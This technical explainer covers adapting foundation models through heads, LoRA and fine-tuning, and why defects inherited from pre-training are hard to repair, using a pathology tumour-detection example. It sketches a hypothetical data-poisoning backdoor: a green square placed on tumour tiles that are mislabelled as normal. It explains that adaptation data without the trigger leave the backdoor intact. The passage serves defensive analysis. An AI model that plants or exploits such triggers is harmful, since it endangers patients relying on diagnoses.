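# Adapting foundation models with limited access, and why defects from pre-training are hard to repair that way

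## What does it mean to adapt a model without retraining it?

A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains once on broad data and other people then adapt to many tasks. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, and chose the word "foundation" because such a model is incomplete by itself. The first, large training run is called pre-training. Few users can repeat it, because the computing power costs too much and the developer often keeps the data private. Adapting a model without retraining it means keeping what pre-training produced and changing only the input, the output, a last layer, or a limited set of numbers inside the model. This works well enough to have become the normal way to build AI software, but it works less well when the pre-training data were flawed.

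### The parts of an adapted model

Suppose a hospital laboratory wants software that detects whether a small square of a digitised tissue slide (a "tile") contains tumour. The laboratory has a few thousand labelled tiles, far too few to train a large image model from scratch, so it downloads one that somebody else has pre-trained on a huge collection of slides. Most of the download is weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Pre-training set these weights through many small adjustments, each meant to reduce the model's error on a practice task such as reconstructing a hidden part of an image.

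The network converts a tile's pixels into a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, called features. A final layer, the head, converts the features into a score for each possible answer, then converts the scores into probabilities, such as 0.92 for tumour and 0.08 for normal. The original head was built for the practice task, so the laboratory discards it and trains a new one. A text classifier has the same structure but takes a sentence instead of a tile.

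In symbols, the adapted model is g(f(x)). Here x is the input, f is the pre-trained part and g is the part that the user trains. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Noisy Foundation Models*, use these letters and let g stand for anything from a linear head to small modules inside the network. For a linear head,

g(z) = softmax(Wz + b), with z = f(x),

where W holds one row of weights per class, b holds one offset per class, and softmax rescales the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. With a thousand features and two classes, the laboratory trains 2,002 numbers. The frozen part may have hundreds of millions.

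Because g's only input is the features from f, it must give the same answer for two different tiles if f gives them the same features, no matter how complex g is or how long the laboratory trains it.

### Levels of access

How much a user can adapt a model depends on the access its developer gives them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) takes three terms for levels of access from software testing. Black-box access lets users query the model and see its outputs, grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access covers the whole system, including its weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three levels. Both papers are concerned with access for outside evaluators. For someone who wants to repair a model, a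 finer division into five levels is more useful.

At the lowest level of access, the user sends text and receives text, usually through an API (an online connection that the provider runs). The user can rewrite the prompt, put worked examples in it, or filter the answers, but nothing inside the model changes. Bommasani and colleagues cite a finding that a well-tuned prompt can help as much as around 100 training examples.

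At the next level of access, the provider also returns output probabilities. The laboratory could then flag every tile with a tumour probability above 0.3 instead of 0.5, or train a small corrective model on the probabilities. Providers have a reason to withhold them because, as Charnock and colleagues note, an outsider can use them to infer private details such as the model's size.

At the third level, the user gets the model's features and trains a new head on them. The simplest case is linear probing, where the head is a single linear layer. Researchers also use linear probing to measure how good a model's features are. To train a head, the user needs only the feature vector for each input, not access to the weights.

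LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, adds the product of two small trained matrices to a frozen weight matrix inside the network, so the features themselves can change. Strictly speaking, f is then no longer fixed, although its original weights are. A user can sometimes do this without having the weights. *Federated Foundation Language Model Post-Training Should Focus on Open-Source Models* (2025) describes services that host an open model and let customers train add-on modules through a restricted interface.

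A user who has all the weights can do full fine-tuning, which can change every one of them. This differs from repeating pre-training because it starts from the pre-trained weights and normally uses far less data.

None of the five levels includes the pre-training data. Casper and colleagues put data, code and documentation in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. The distinction matters here because a laboratory can have every weight of its tumour model and still not know which slides the model was trained on.

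### What can be wrong upstream

That faults pass from a foundation model to its descendants is an old worry by the standards of the field. Bommasani and colleagues warned in 2021 that all adapted models inherit the defects of the model beneath them. Chen, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models*, gave the problem the name and definition that later work on repair has taken up. Catastrophic inheritance, in their definition, is the harmful effect on downstream tasks that an adapted model has learned and inherited from large but possibly biased pre-training data. They write it as

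CI = g(D_down, f(D_up, M, A_up), A_down).

D_up and A_up are the pre-training data and method, M is the model, and D_down and A_down are the user's data and adaptation method. (The letters f and g have new meanings here, with f now the result of pre-training and g a measure of the harm.) The formula lists the factors involved but isn't specific enough to calculate the harm, and the paper leaves finding the actual form of f and g to future research. It is still useful because it makes the harm depend on both pre-training and adaptation, so the same upstream fault can be serious for one user and irrelevant to another.

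Upstream defects come in several kinds, and they leave different traces in a model.

Wrong labels are the most familiar defect in pre-training data. Many vision models have been pre-trained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) rechecked its validation images and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. For example, a picture labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge, and a snake labelled as a Saharan horned viper is a sidewinder. Researchers use the validation images to score models, not to train them, so the 12% is only a hint about the training labels. For models that learn from pictures with captions, the equivalent fault is a caption that does not match its picture.

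A spurious correlation is a link that holds in the training data but not in general. Laboratories stain and scan tissue differently, so each one's slides have a recognisable look. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) trained simple classifiers on the frozen features of ten pathology models, using 2,000 tiles that covered five cancer types and five medical centres. With the features of one model, Phikon-v2, a linear classifier named the medical centre correctly 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83% of the time. Each cancer type came from a different organ, so the features identified the medical centre more reliably than the organ. A nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the most similar tiles. When it got a cancer type wrong, the closest misleading tiles came from the same centre as the test tile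 in more than 95% of cases, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

This is why a single accuracy figure can mislead. An in-domain test uses data like the adaptation data. For example, the laboratory trains on tiles from hospitals A and B and tests on other tiles from the same hospitals. An out-of-domain test uses data that differ, such as tiles from hospital C. Chen and colleagues run this second kind of test on everyday pictures, training a head on photographs and testing it on sketches. If most of the tumour tiles came from hospital A, a head that only recognises hospital A will pass the in-domain test and fail at hospital C. De Jong and colleagues raise this doubt about their own results, because the models that were better at identifying cancer type also tended to be better at identifying the centre.

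Missing material is harder to notice because there is no error to find. Language models read text in pieces called tokens, and the developer fixes the list of possible tokens before pre-training. In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) used seven such lists to split the same 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into tokens in 31 languages. With the newest commercial list, from 2024, Amharic needs 6.8 times as many tokens as English, so the same page costs 6.8 times as much where providers charge by the token. Câmara declares a conflict of interest, having founded a company that builds competing models, but the count uses public texts and tools. Someone who fine-tunes the model on Amharic inherits its token list with the rest of the model.

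Unwanted material is text or images that the developer would have removed if anyone had noticed them. *No Second Run* (2026) describes a model that, during its pre-training project, gave odd, repetitive answers to greetings and common questions. AI agents traced these patterns to particular faults in the data pipeline. One set of files held sensitive information and configuration text, which the model had started to reproduce. The developers changed the pipeline and tested the model again, a remedy available only to people who control the data.

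Backdoors are triggers that someone plants in a model on purpose. For example, someone could add a few hundred tumour tiles to a public slide collection, each with a small green square in one corner and described as normal tissue. A model that learns the association will classify ordinary tiles well but call any tumour with a green square healthy. Chen and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate that a fine-tuned model has roughly an even chance of inheriting weaknesses of this sort from the model it was built on.

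### Why a repair can fail

A downstream user who tries to correct one of these defects can fail for four separate reasons, and addressing one reason may not help with another.

The features may no longer carry the information that the task needs. *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (2026) measures how strongly brain-scan data group by scanning site and by diagnosis, using a statistic that compares the differences between groups with the spread within them. On one dataset, a conventional measure of connectivity between brain networks scored 1.74 for site and 12.52 for diagnosis. The features of a pre-trained model called BrainLM scored 717 for site and 0.15 for diagnosis. A second pre-trained model, SwiFT, scored 6.78 and 8.24 on the same dataset, so the scans did contain the diagnostic signal and BrainLM lost nearly all of it. A trained head might still recover some of that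 signal from BrainLM's features, since the statistic is computed over the whole feature vector, but there would be little to recover.

The useful signal can still be present when a nuisance signal is strong, though. *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models* (2025) reports an adversarial method that trains a model to do its task while making the hospital hard to identify. The method reduced the hospital signal and left disease accuracy about the same (0.93 against 0.94 for the best model). In that case both signals were present, and the problem was to separate them.

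The adaptation data may never trigger the defect. Training adjusts g to reduce the average error over the user's own examples, so it changes a behaviour that appears in none of them only by accident. If no tile in the laboratory's collection has a green square, the laboratory can train to perfect accuracy with the backdoor intact. Unbalanced data are worse, because training rewards the shortcut if the tumour tiles come mostly from one hospital. Chen and colleagues add that fine-tuning can hide the effects of a bias without removing them.

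The update a user is allowed to make may be too small or in the wrong direction. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) found that switching scanners seems to shift a model's features by a nearly constant amount. They conclude that subtracting this shift would only partly fix the problem, because the ability to recognise the same tissue across scanners develops deep inside the network. They inferred this from comparing layers and did not test the fix directly. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes something closer to a direct test, in which Kömen and colleagues standardised the images' colours and also corrected the features, but performance still dropped between medical centres.

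Fine-tuning the network itself did more. Before Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned Phikon-v2, an automatic grouping of its features for lymph-node tiles matched the medical centre moderately well (0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) but did not match tumour status (0.00). Afterwards, the scores were 0.01 for the centre and 0.67 for tumour status, at five centres whose data were not used in the fine-tuning.

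Even with access to the weights, further training may not change a model enough to remove a defect. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) compares language models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, and finds that groups of problematic words in the final layer survive it. The proposed explanation is that this training alters only 5–30% of the parameters, and that a small, scattered change rarely turns the main directions of a large matrix. The finding concerns only the geometry of one layer, and an assistant may well have learned not to use the words. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds similar persistence in reward models, which score other models' answers during training. Differences that trace back to pre-training remained when the researchers varied the source and amount of later training data.

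Finally, the user may not know about the defect. Filiot and colleagues could target scanner differences because pathologists have complained about them for years. Users get no such warning about a planted trigger, and Casper and colleagues judge that queries alone are unreliable for finding backdoors and other failures that ordinary test sets miss. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes the sources and effects of even social bias as poorly understood, although many people have looked for it. The developers in *No Second Run* found the sensitive files because they could open the training data. A customer who saw the same output through an API could have blocked it but could not have known what else the files contained.

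## How does LoRA change a model, and how much can it change?

LoRA can change a model's features as well as its head, so in principle it can turn one model into almost any other of the same size if the correction it adds to the frozen weights is large enough. But training finds only some of the possible corrections, and the user cannot tell from a good test score which one it found.

### The equation and its parts

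A weight matrix W turns a vector x into another vector, Wx. A language model has hundreds of these matrices. Some belong to attention layers, which carry information from one position in the text to another. Others belong to multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each position separately and hold most of the parameters.

Full fine-tuning replaces W with W + ΔW and can set every entry of ΔW freely. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, suspected that a new task needs a much simpler change than that. Earlier researchers had found that a pre-trained language model still learns efficiently when training can move its weights only within a small random subspace. Hu and colleagues therefore wrote the change as the product of two thin matrices:

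W' = W + (α/r)BA.

If W has m rows and n columns, A has r rows and n columns, and B has m rows and r columns. The user chooses r, the rank, and α, a constant that sets the strength of the correction. For an input x this gives

W'x = Wx + (α/r)B(Ax).

A reduces x to r numbers, each a weighted sum of the entries of x. B then expands those numbers into a correction the same length as the original output. At rank 1 the correction is always a multiple of one fixed vector, and at rank 16 it is a weighted sum of sixteen fixed vectors. The correction depends on x only through the r numbers, so if Ax = 0, then W'x = Wx exactly. Suppose one component of x in the tumour model represents the planted green square. If no row of A responds to that component, this layer will process the square just as it did before.

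Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the adapted model is initially identical to the pre-trained one. A and B can't both start at zero, because the gradients used to adjust them would then also be zero and training could never begin. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W'. By the chain rule, the gradient for B is (α/r)GAᵀ and the gradient for A is (α/r)BᵀG. With a random A and a zero B, the first step changes only B, and A starts to change once B is no longer zero.

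*LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman and colleagues, Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) explains why the equation divides by r. BA is a sum of r matrices, each the product of a column of B and the matching row of A. Dividing by r turns the sum into an average, so the expected first update is the same at every rank. In practice, the early learning curves for different ranks were so close that the researchers worried a bug was making their code ignore the rank setting.

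For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W, full fine-tuning trains 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, A and B have 65,536 numbers each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.78% of the full count. Their total grows in proportion to the rank, and at rank 2,048 A and B together have as many numbers as W.

LoRA saves a lot of memory. With GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The savings in time are less certain. Thinking Machines Lab calculates that LoRA needs slightly more than two-thirds of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning, but Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) found in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* that standard LoRA software tended to train more slowly than full fine-tuning.

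Other add-on methods put their trained numbers elsewhere. Adapters, in the narrow sense, are small extra layers that the data must pass through in sequence. In tests by Hu and colleagues they slowed GPT-2 medium by 21–30% when it processed one short text at a time. Prompt tuning places trained vectors in front of the input, and prefix tuning feeds them into the attention calculation. Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, point out that both lengthen the context the model has to process. They also leave the MLP layers unadapted, and many researchers suspect that those layers store factual knowledge. LoRA has neither drawback. After training, the user can add (α/r)BA to W once and run the model at its original speed, or subtract it again to get the old model back. (Researchers often call the pair B and A an adapter too.)

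### What a low-rank update can represent

Any matrix stretches its input along perpendicular directions, each by a factor called a singular value. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. If the ideal correction to a matrix has singular values 10, 5, 1 and 0.1, the best rank-2 correction reproduces the directions with factors 10 and 5 and leaves an error of size 1. The best rank-3 correction leaves an error of 0.1. The number of parameters LoRA trains grows with the rank, so a repair spread evenly over thousands of directions takes far more parameters than one that needs only a few strong directions.

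Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, extended this reasoning to whole networks. They started with a frozen network of L linear layers and a target matrix, and called the difference between the two E. If each layer gets a correction of rank R, the smallest error that LoRA can reach is

σ(RL + 1) of E,

the singular value of E in position RL + 1, counting from the largest. The ranks of the separate layers add up, so 32 layers with rank-16 corrections can together make an overall change of rank 512. The result needs a mild technical condition, which random matrices satisfy with probability one.

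Real networks also apply a non-linear function between layers. For fully connected networks, Zeng and Lee proved that LoRA can reproduce a smaller target network exactly if the rank is at least the frozen network's width times the target's depth, divided by the frozen network's depth. At rank 256, for example, LoRA could make a frozen network 4,096 wide and 32 layers deep match any two-layer target of the same width. For transformers, the design behind today's language models, a rank of half the embedding size (the length of each token's vector) is enough to match any target of the same size. The proof uses a simplified transformer without the connections that let a signal skip a layer.

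These theorems hold even if the frozen network is random. Training only the later layers is much weaker. Zeng and Lee showed that if the first layer of a random network stays frozen, no setting of the remaining layers can match even a one-layer target. LoRA avoids this limit because it can correct every layer, including the first.

If the rank is high enough, then, an upstream defect's form alone does not prevent LoRA from correcting it. But Zeng and Lee proved only that a suitable correction exists. They constructed it from the weights of the target model, which in a repair would be a model without the defect, and nobody trying to repair a model has those weights. The ranks in the theorems are sufficient but not always necessary. In small tests with networks 16 units wide, the error fell almost to zero at rank 8, as the theory predicts, and a network already trained on similar data needed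 a lower rank.

### How much an adapter can learn

Hu and colleagues reported that LoRA matched full fine-tuning, sometimes at rank 1 or 2, but many of their tasks were easy by later standards. Biderman and colleagues compared the two methods on harder tasks, training Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on programming and mathematics. Some runs used up to 20 billion tokens of raw code or mathematical web pages. Others used question-and-answer collections of 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics. The table shows the share of test problems that each method solved at its best.

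| Training data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 256 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw code | 26.3% | 22.4% |
| Mathematical web pages | 29.3% | 20.3% |
| Code questions and answers | 49.7% | 49.8% |
| Maths questions and answers | 64.2% | 63.4% |

Rank 256 was enough to match or nearly match full fine-tuning when training on the question-and-answer data, but not when training on billions of tokens of raw text. Lower ranks did worse on code. After four passes through the code questions, the model trained at rank 64 solved 41.7% of the test problems, and the one trained at rank 16 solved 35.8%.

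LoRA also did less damage to other abilities. After training on the code questions, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 41.4% on three tests of common sense and school science, and the rank-64 model averaged 50.9%. The difference nearly vanished for mathematics at rank 256. Forgetting is normally unwanted, but removing a defect from pre-training requires the model to forget something. A method that preserves more of what pre-training produced may also preserve more of the defects. Biderman and colleagues measured only useful abilities, so their results don't show whether this happens.

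Biderman and colleagues also found that full fine-tuning on raw code did not make low-rank changes. Capturing 90% of the variation in its changes took 10 to 100 times the rank that LoRA users typically choose. This is weaker evidence against LoRA than it looks, because adding faint random noise to a matrix produces a similar pattern. They also note that a low-rank solution might exist even if full fine-tuning does not find it.

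Thinking Machines Lab then looked for a general rule for when LoRA falls behind. It varied the rank from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and searched for the best learning rate (the size of each training step) in every condition. It compared the loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rather than test scores. Most of the supervised runs used one instruction-following dataset and one reasoning dataset.

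High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning had almost the same learning curves. Lower-rank adapters followed the same curve at first but then learned more slowly, with the lowest ranks slowing soonest. Thinking Machines Lab attributes this to the adapter running out of capacity. This fits the earlier results on raw text, because billions of tokens contain far more information than a small adapter can hold.

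The match depends on which matrices the user adapts with LoRA. Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention matrices. On Llama-3.1-8B, rank 256 on the attention matrices did worse than rank 128 on the MLP matrices, although both settings train about 250 million numbers. Adapting both did no better than adapting the MLP matrices alone.

The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning (9.8 times in a fit across 14 models). Thinking Machines Lab has no adequate theoretical explanation for this ratio. A user who copies a learning rate from full fine-tuning could easily conclude that LoRA cannot make a repair when the training steps were too small. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) also describes LoRA as more sensitive to such settings than full fine-tuning. LoRA's performance also suffered more than full fine-tuning's when each training step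 averaged over a large batch of examples, and a higher rank did not help.

A rough calculation shows when an adapter should run out of capacity. Thinking Machines Lab cites earlier work in which networks stored about 2 bits of information per parameter. At that rate, a rank-16 adapter for one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix could hold about 262,000 bits. Memorising a typical text dataset takes at most about 1 bit per token. Learning its general patterns should take less, but nobody has a reliable way to measure how much less.

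The estimate is easier for reinforcement learning, where the model tries a problem and training rewards it for a correct answer. In one experiment Thinking Machines Lab used about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each. If every attempt yields one bit (right or wrong), training supplies

10,000 × 32 × 1 = 320,000 bits.

A rank-1 adapter on every weight matrix of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, almost ten times that number. If each parameter stores 2 bits, the margin is nearly twentyfold. The argument for the one-bit figure is that the reward affects the update only through a single number per attempt, so the update cannot contain more information about the reward than that number does. This argument applies to the common algorithms that score a whole answer at once, and other algorithms might extract more information per attempt.

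The experiments agreed with the estimate. Rank 1 reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of such runs. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the result, describes a rank-1 run on a smaller model, SmolLM3-3B, with a learning rate ten times higher than in the full fine-tuning run. The two runs' reward curves matched over 500 steps, though only on the training problems, not on new ones.

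The same arithmetic suggests that a small repair will seldom fail for lack of capacity. Suppose the hospital laboratory has 5,000 tiles, each labelled tumour or normal. The labels contain at most 5,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter on a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix already has 8,192 parameters. If no tile contains a green square, the labels contain no information about the green square, and raising the rank to 512 would not add any.

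### Equal scores, different solutions

Two models can have the same accuracy on the user's task and still differ in ways the task does not test. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues looked for such differences by comparing the singular vectors of each weight matrix before and after training. These vectors are the directions the matrix stretches, and the singular values measure how much it stretches them. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the existing directions, while LoRA added new ones with large singular values, which they called intruder dimensions.

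Their definition uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. A singular vector y of the trained matrix is an intruder dimension if

max cos(y, xᵢ) < ε,

where the maximum runs over all singular vectors xᵢ of the original matrix and ε is a threshold that the researcher chooses. It may seem impossible for a vector to be unlike all of them, since together they span the whole space. But a vector spread evenly over 4,096 perpendicular directions has a cosine of only 1/64 with each. An intruder dimension can therefore be a new mixture of many old directions.

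Shuttleworth and colleagues examined RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on six classification tasks, along with larger Llama models trained on code, mathematics or instruction following. In Llama-2-7B, intruder dimensions appeared among the ten strongest directions at ranks up to 256, but not in a rank-2,048 model trained on mathematics. Full fine-tuning almost never produced them, even with a generous threshold for counting them.

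Intruder dimensions affect how the model behaves outside the task. In RoBERTa models trained at different learning rates, their number correlated strongly with forgetting (rank correlation 0.97) but had no statistically significant relation to task accuracy. The correlation with forgetting was weaker in Llama-2-7B, at 0.59. Keeping the scaling constant α at 8 for every rank produced more intruder dimensions and more forgetting than setting it to twice the rank, with equivalent task scores.

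An intervention gives better evidence than these correlations. Shuttleworth and colleagues took the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix, with singular value σ and singular vectors u and v, and rescaled it after training:

W_new = W' + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ.

Setting λ to 1 leaves the direction unchanged, and setting it to 0 removes it. In a Llama model trained on mathematics at rank 256, setting λ to 0.3 reduced forgetting by a third and test accuracy by 0.1%. Forgetting increased when the researchers instead shrank an original direction of similar strength.

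Intruder dimensions cause some of the forgetting in LoRA models, but they cannot explain why fully fine-tuned models usually forget more, since those models have almost none of them. LoRA lost its advantage when the learning rate was high, and also when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each LoRA update into the weights before starting the next task. Every task added its own intruder dimensions, and the LoRA models lost earlier skills faster than the fully fine-tuned one. Fixing a model's defects one at a time with a series of merged LoRA updates could cause the same problem.

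LoRA and full fine-tuning also seem to rely on different features of the data. *On the Simplicity-Similarity Tradeoff of LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning* (ICLR 2026) reports that full fine-tuning tends towards simple features whatever the task, while LoRA tends towards features that were already common in the pre-training data. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* cites a related finding that LoRA shifted a model's word-by-word predictions less than full fine-tuning did.

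This tendency can help or hurt a repair. If tumour tiles in the laboratory's own collection happen to carry a pen mark that was rare in pre-training, LoRA may be less likely than full fine-tuning to use the mark as a shortcut. A hospital's staining style, however, is visually simple and, in a model such as Phikon-v2, very prominent in the features. If the finding carries over to pathology models, neither LoRA nor full fine-tuning will avoid that shortcut unless the adaptation data counteract it.

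LoRA can add new directions to the weights while still relying on features the model already has, because a new direction in a weight matrix can be a new combination of old features. Hu and colleagues similarly suggested in 2021 that LoRA amplifies features that the model had learned in pre-training but did not emphasise.

### Why training uses less than the rank allows

The rank a user sets is only an upper limit. Researchers measure how much of it training uses with the effective rank. To calculate it, divide each singular value of the correction by their sum, which gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and then take

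effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If one singular value makes up 97% of the total and the other three make up 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2, although the ordinary rank is still 4.

In *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, Sawada and Goyal (2026) measured how much of their available rank LoRA adapters used when trained on a mixture of school mathematics, instructions in Hausa and Czech–English translation. They gave Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, adapters of rank 896, the highest possible for the matrices they adapted. The average effective rank was 361. Across several training sets, adapters used a smaller share of their rank as the configured rank rose.

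Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping, in *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, found a similar result using stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. They trained RoBERTa models on three language tasks, with LoRA ranks from 1 to the full width of the layer. The stable rank of the correction hardly grew as the allowed rank increased. At full width, LoRA could represent any change that full fine-tuning can make, yet it often did not move towards the same solution. They therefore suspect that the cause is the optimisation rather than the limit on rank.

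Researchers disagree about whether this is a problem. Awofeso and colleagues see it as a strength, because validation accuracy fell once the stable rank of the whole adapted matrix had moved too far from its original value. Sawada and Goyal see it as wasted capacity, and tested this by changing the training objective to reward a higher effective rank. When the model was trained on the mixed data, the change lowered perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) from 4.77 to 4.53 on that data and from 19.6 to 14.65 on Wikipedia text, which stood in for the pre-training data, so the model learned slightly more and forgot less.

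I find these results easier to reconcile than the interpretations.

A small correction spread evenly over many directions has a high effective rank, but it barely changes the stable rank of the large matrix LoRA adds it to. Sawada and Goyal also have the stronger kind of evidence, because they deliberately changed the effective rank, while Awofeso and colleagues observed an association.

Sawada and Goyal's measurements also complicate the account of intruder dimensions. Every method that learned their mixture well, including training the same matrices without a rank limit, put most of its singular-value total on directions with no close counterpart in the original weights. The share was 0.96 for standard LoRA and 0.97 for the version that forgot much less. Shuttleworth and colleagues measured something different, the number of new directions among the ten strongest, so the findings do not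 directly contradict each other. But new directions alone evidently do not determine how much a model forgets, and their relative strengths seem to matter too.

The kind of training affects that balance. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, trained rank-16 adapters on maths problems with eight Llama and Qwen models. The effective rank fell under reinforcement learning at every learning rate they tried, but began to rise after about 25 steps under supervised training at moderate learning rates. They traced the difference to the reinforcement learning algorithm's subtraction of the average reward for all attempts at a problem from the reward for each attempt. Two users who set the same rank can therefore get corrections of quite different breadth.

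Pre-training can also make a good correction harder to find. *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning* (Nwemadji, Loureiro and Barbier, 2026) analyses a model small enough to solve mathematically. In the simplest version, the task is linear, and the correct output for an input x is ω*·x, where ω* is an unknown direction of length one. Pre-training supplies μω*, where μ is between 0 and 1. LoRA has to learn the rest, (1 − μ)ω*, by adding uω, a direction ω with strength u.

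At the start u is close to zero and ω is random. In 1,000 dimensions, the overlap m between a random direction and ω* is typically only about 0.03. While both numbers are small, gradient descent on half the squared error changes them at the rates

du/dt = (1 − μ)m − u and dm/dt = (1 − μ)u.

Neither can grow without the other, and the factor 1 − μ weakens the link between them. The equations give an early growth rate of (√(1 + 4(1 − μ)²) − 1)/2. This is about 0.21 for μ = 0.5 and 0.01 for μ = 0.9, so training takes roughly 20 times as long to find the direction that the better pre-trained model lacks. That model also starts with a much smaller error, so the user may not notice the delay. For some non-linear versions of the task, Nwemadji and colleagues prove that training cannot leave this early phase unless the user transforms the labels, for example by squaring them.

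They looked for the same effect in vision transformers, adapting one model from handwritten characters to pictures of clothing and another from photographs of objects to house numbers. Later pre-training checkpoints could be more accurate on the original images but less accurate on the new ones after LoRA tuning. The tasks in each pair are not obviously similar, so a poor match may account for part of the result. The theory, which concerns well-matched tasks, is more relevant to repair. A defect that adds little to the average error on the user's data produces only a weak gradient, so LoRA may take a very long time to find the direction that would correct it, even if the rank is high enough to represent that direction easily.

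## What can retraining only the last layer correct?

Retraining the last layer changes how much weight a model gives to each of its features, but not the features themselves. It can therefore correct a defect if the features still contain the information the task needs and the user has data that show which features are reliable.

### How linear probing works

The hospital laboratory passes each of its labelled tiles through the frozen network once and stores the resulting feature vector z next to the label. It then trains only the linear head's W and b. Training reduces the average cross-entropy loss, which for one tile is

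−ln(probability that the head gives to the correct label).

The loss is 0.11 if the head gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gives it 0.1. If the head gives a tile the tumour probability p, the gradient for the tumour row of W is (p − y)z, where z is the tile's feature vector and y is 1 for a tumour tile and 0 for a normal one. Every update to that row is therefore a multiple of some tile's features.

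Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, point out that this problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The greater danger is that a head with a thousand weights per class memorises a small training set. To prevent this, users normally penalise large weights and choose the strength of the penalty on held-out examples.

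Alain and Bengio used such heads to compare the layers of ResNet-50, an image network with 50 layers. They attached a head to each of many layers and trained it to name the object in the picture. The head on the raw pixels was wrong for 99% of images, and the head after the last block of layers was wrong for 31%. The deeper layers contained no more information about the picture than the pixels did, but it was in a form that a linear head could use.

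### What no head can restore

The data processing inequality is the formal version of this limit. Let X be the input, T its true label, Z = f(X) the features and A = g(Z) the head's answer. Then

I(T; A) ≤ I(T; Z) ≤ I(T; X),

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Each step of processing can lose information about the label, and no later step can get it back.

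Suppose the laboratory tests 500 tumour tiles and 500 normal ones. The network gives 400 of the tumour tiles a vector a and 400 of the normal tiles a vector b. It gives the remaining 100 of each kind the same vector c, perhaps because nothing in pre-training rewarded it for telling those two cell types apart. Any head must give all 200 of these tiles the same answer, so it gets 100 of them wrong, and accuracy cannot exceed 90%. The label carries 1 bit, but given the features it is still completely uncertain for a fifth of the tiles, so the features supply an average of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 bits about the label per tile.

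Exact collisions like this are rare in practice. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) argues that the language model BERT almost never gives two different sentences identical vectors, so its features contain as much information about grammar as the sentences themselves. More often, a distinction is present in the features but too faint or too tangled for a head to learn from the available examples. BrainLM's features, which barely grouped brain scans by diagnosis, may be an example.

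A user can test for it by training a probe. Pimentel and colleagues show that the result gives a lower bound:

I(T; Z) ≥ H(T) − (the probe's cross-entropy in bits),

where H(T) is the uncertainty of the label before anyone looks at the features. If tumour and normal tiles are equally common and the average loss on new tiles is 0.3 bits, the features contain at least 0.7 bits about the diagnosis. A poor probe only makes the bound loose. This is why *Excess Separability* (2026) treats a failed linear probe as weak evidence that a property is absent. The failure shows only that a linear head could not read the property at that layer.

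A probe can also mislead by scoring well only because it has memorised the words. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word a random label, which a probe could learn only by memorising. A small neural network reached 97.3% accuracy on real parts of speech, but also 92.8% on the random labels. Linear probes generally showed a wider gap, as Belinkov (2021) also notes in *Probing Classifiers*. Pimentel and colleagues reply that learning the task and finding the information are the same thing, so researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train. This dispute matters less for repair than for interpretation, because a head that works on new tiles is useful whichever side is right.

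Even a sound positive result shows only that the features contain the information. A linear classifier could identify the medical centre from Phikon-v2's features, so a head trained to detect tumours could use the centre as a shortcut. Whether it does depends on its training data.

### When the right feature is present but outweighed

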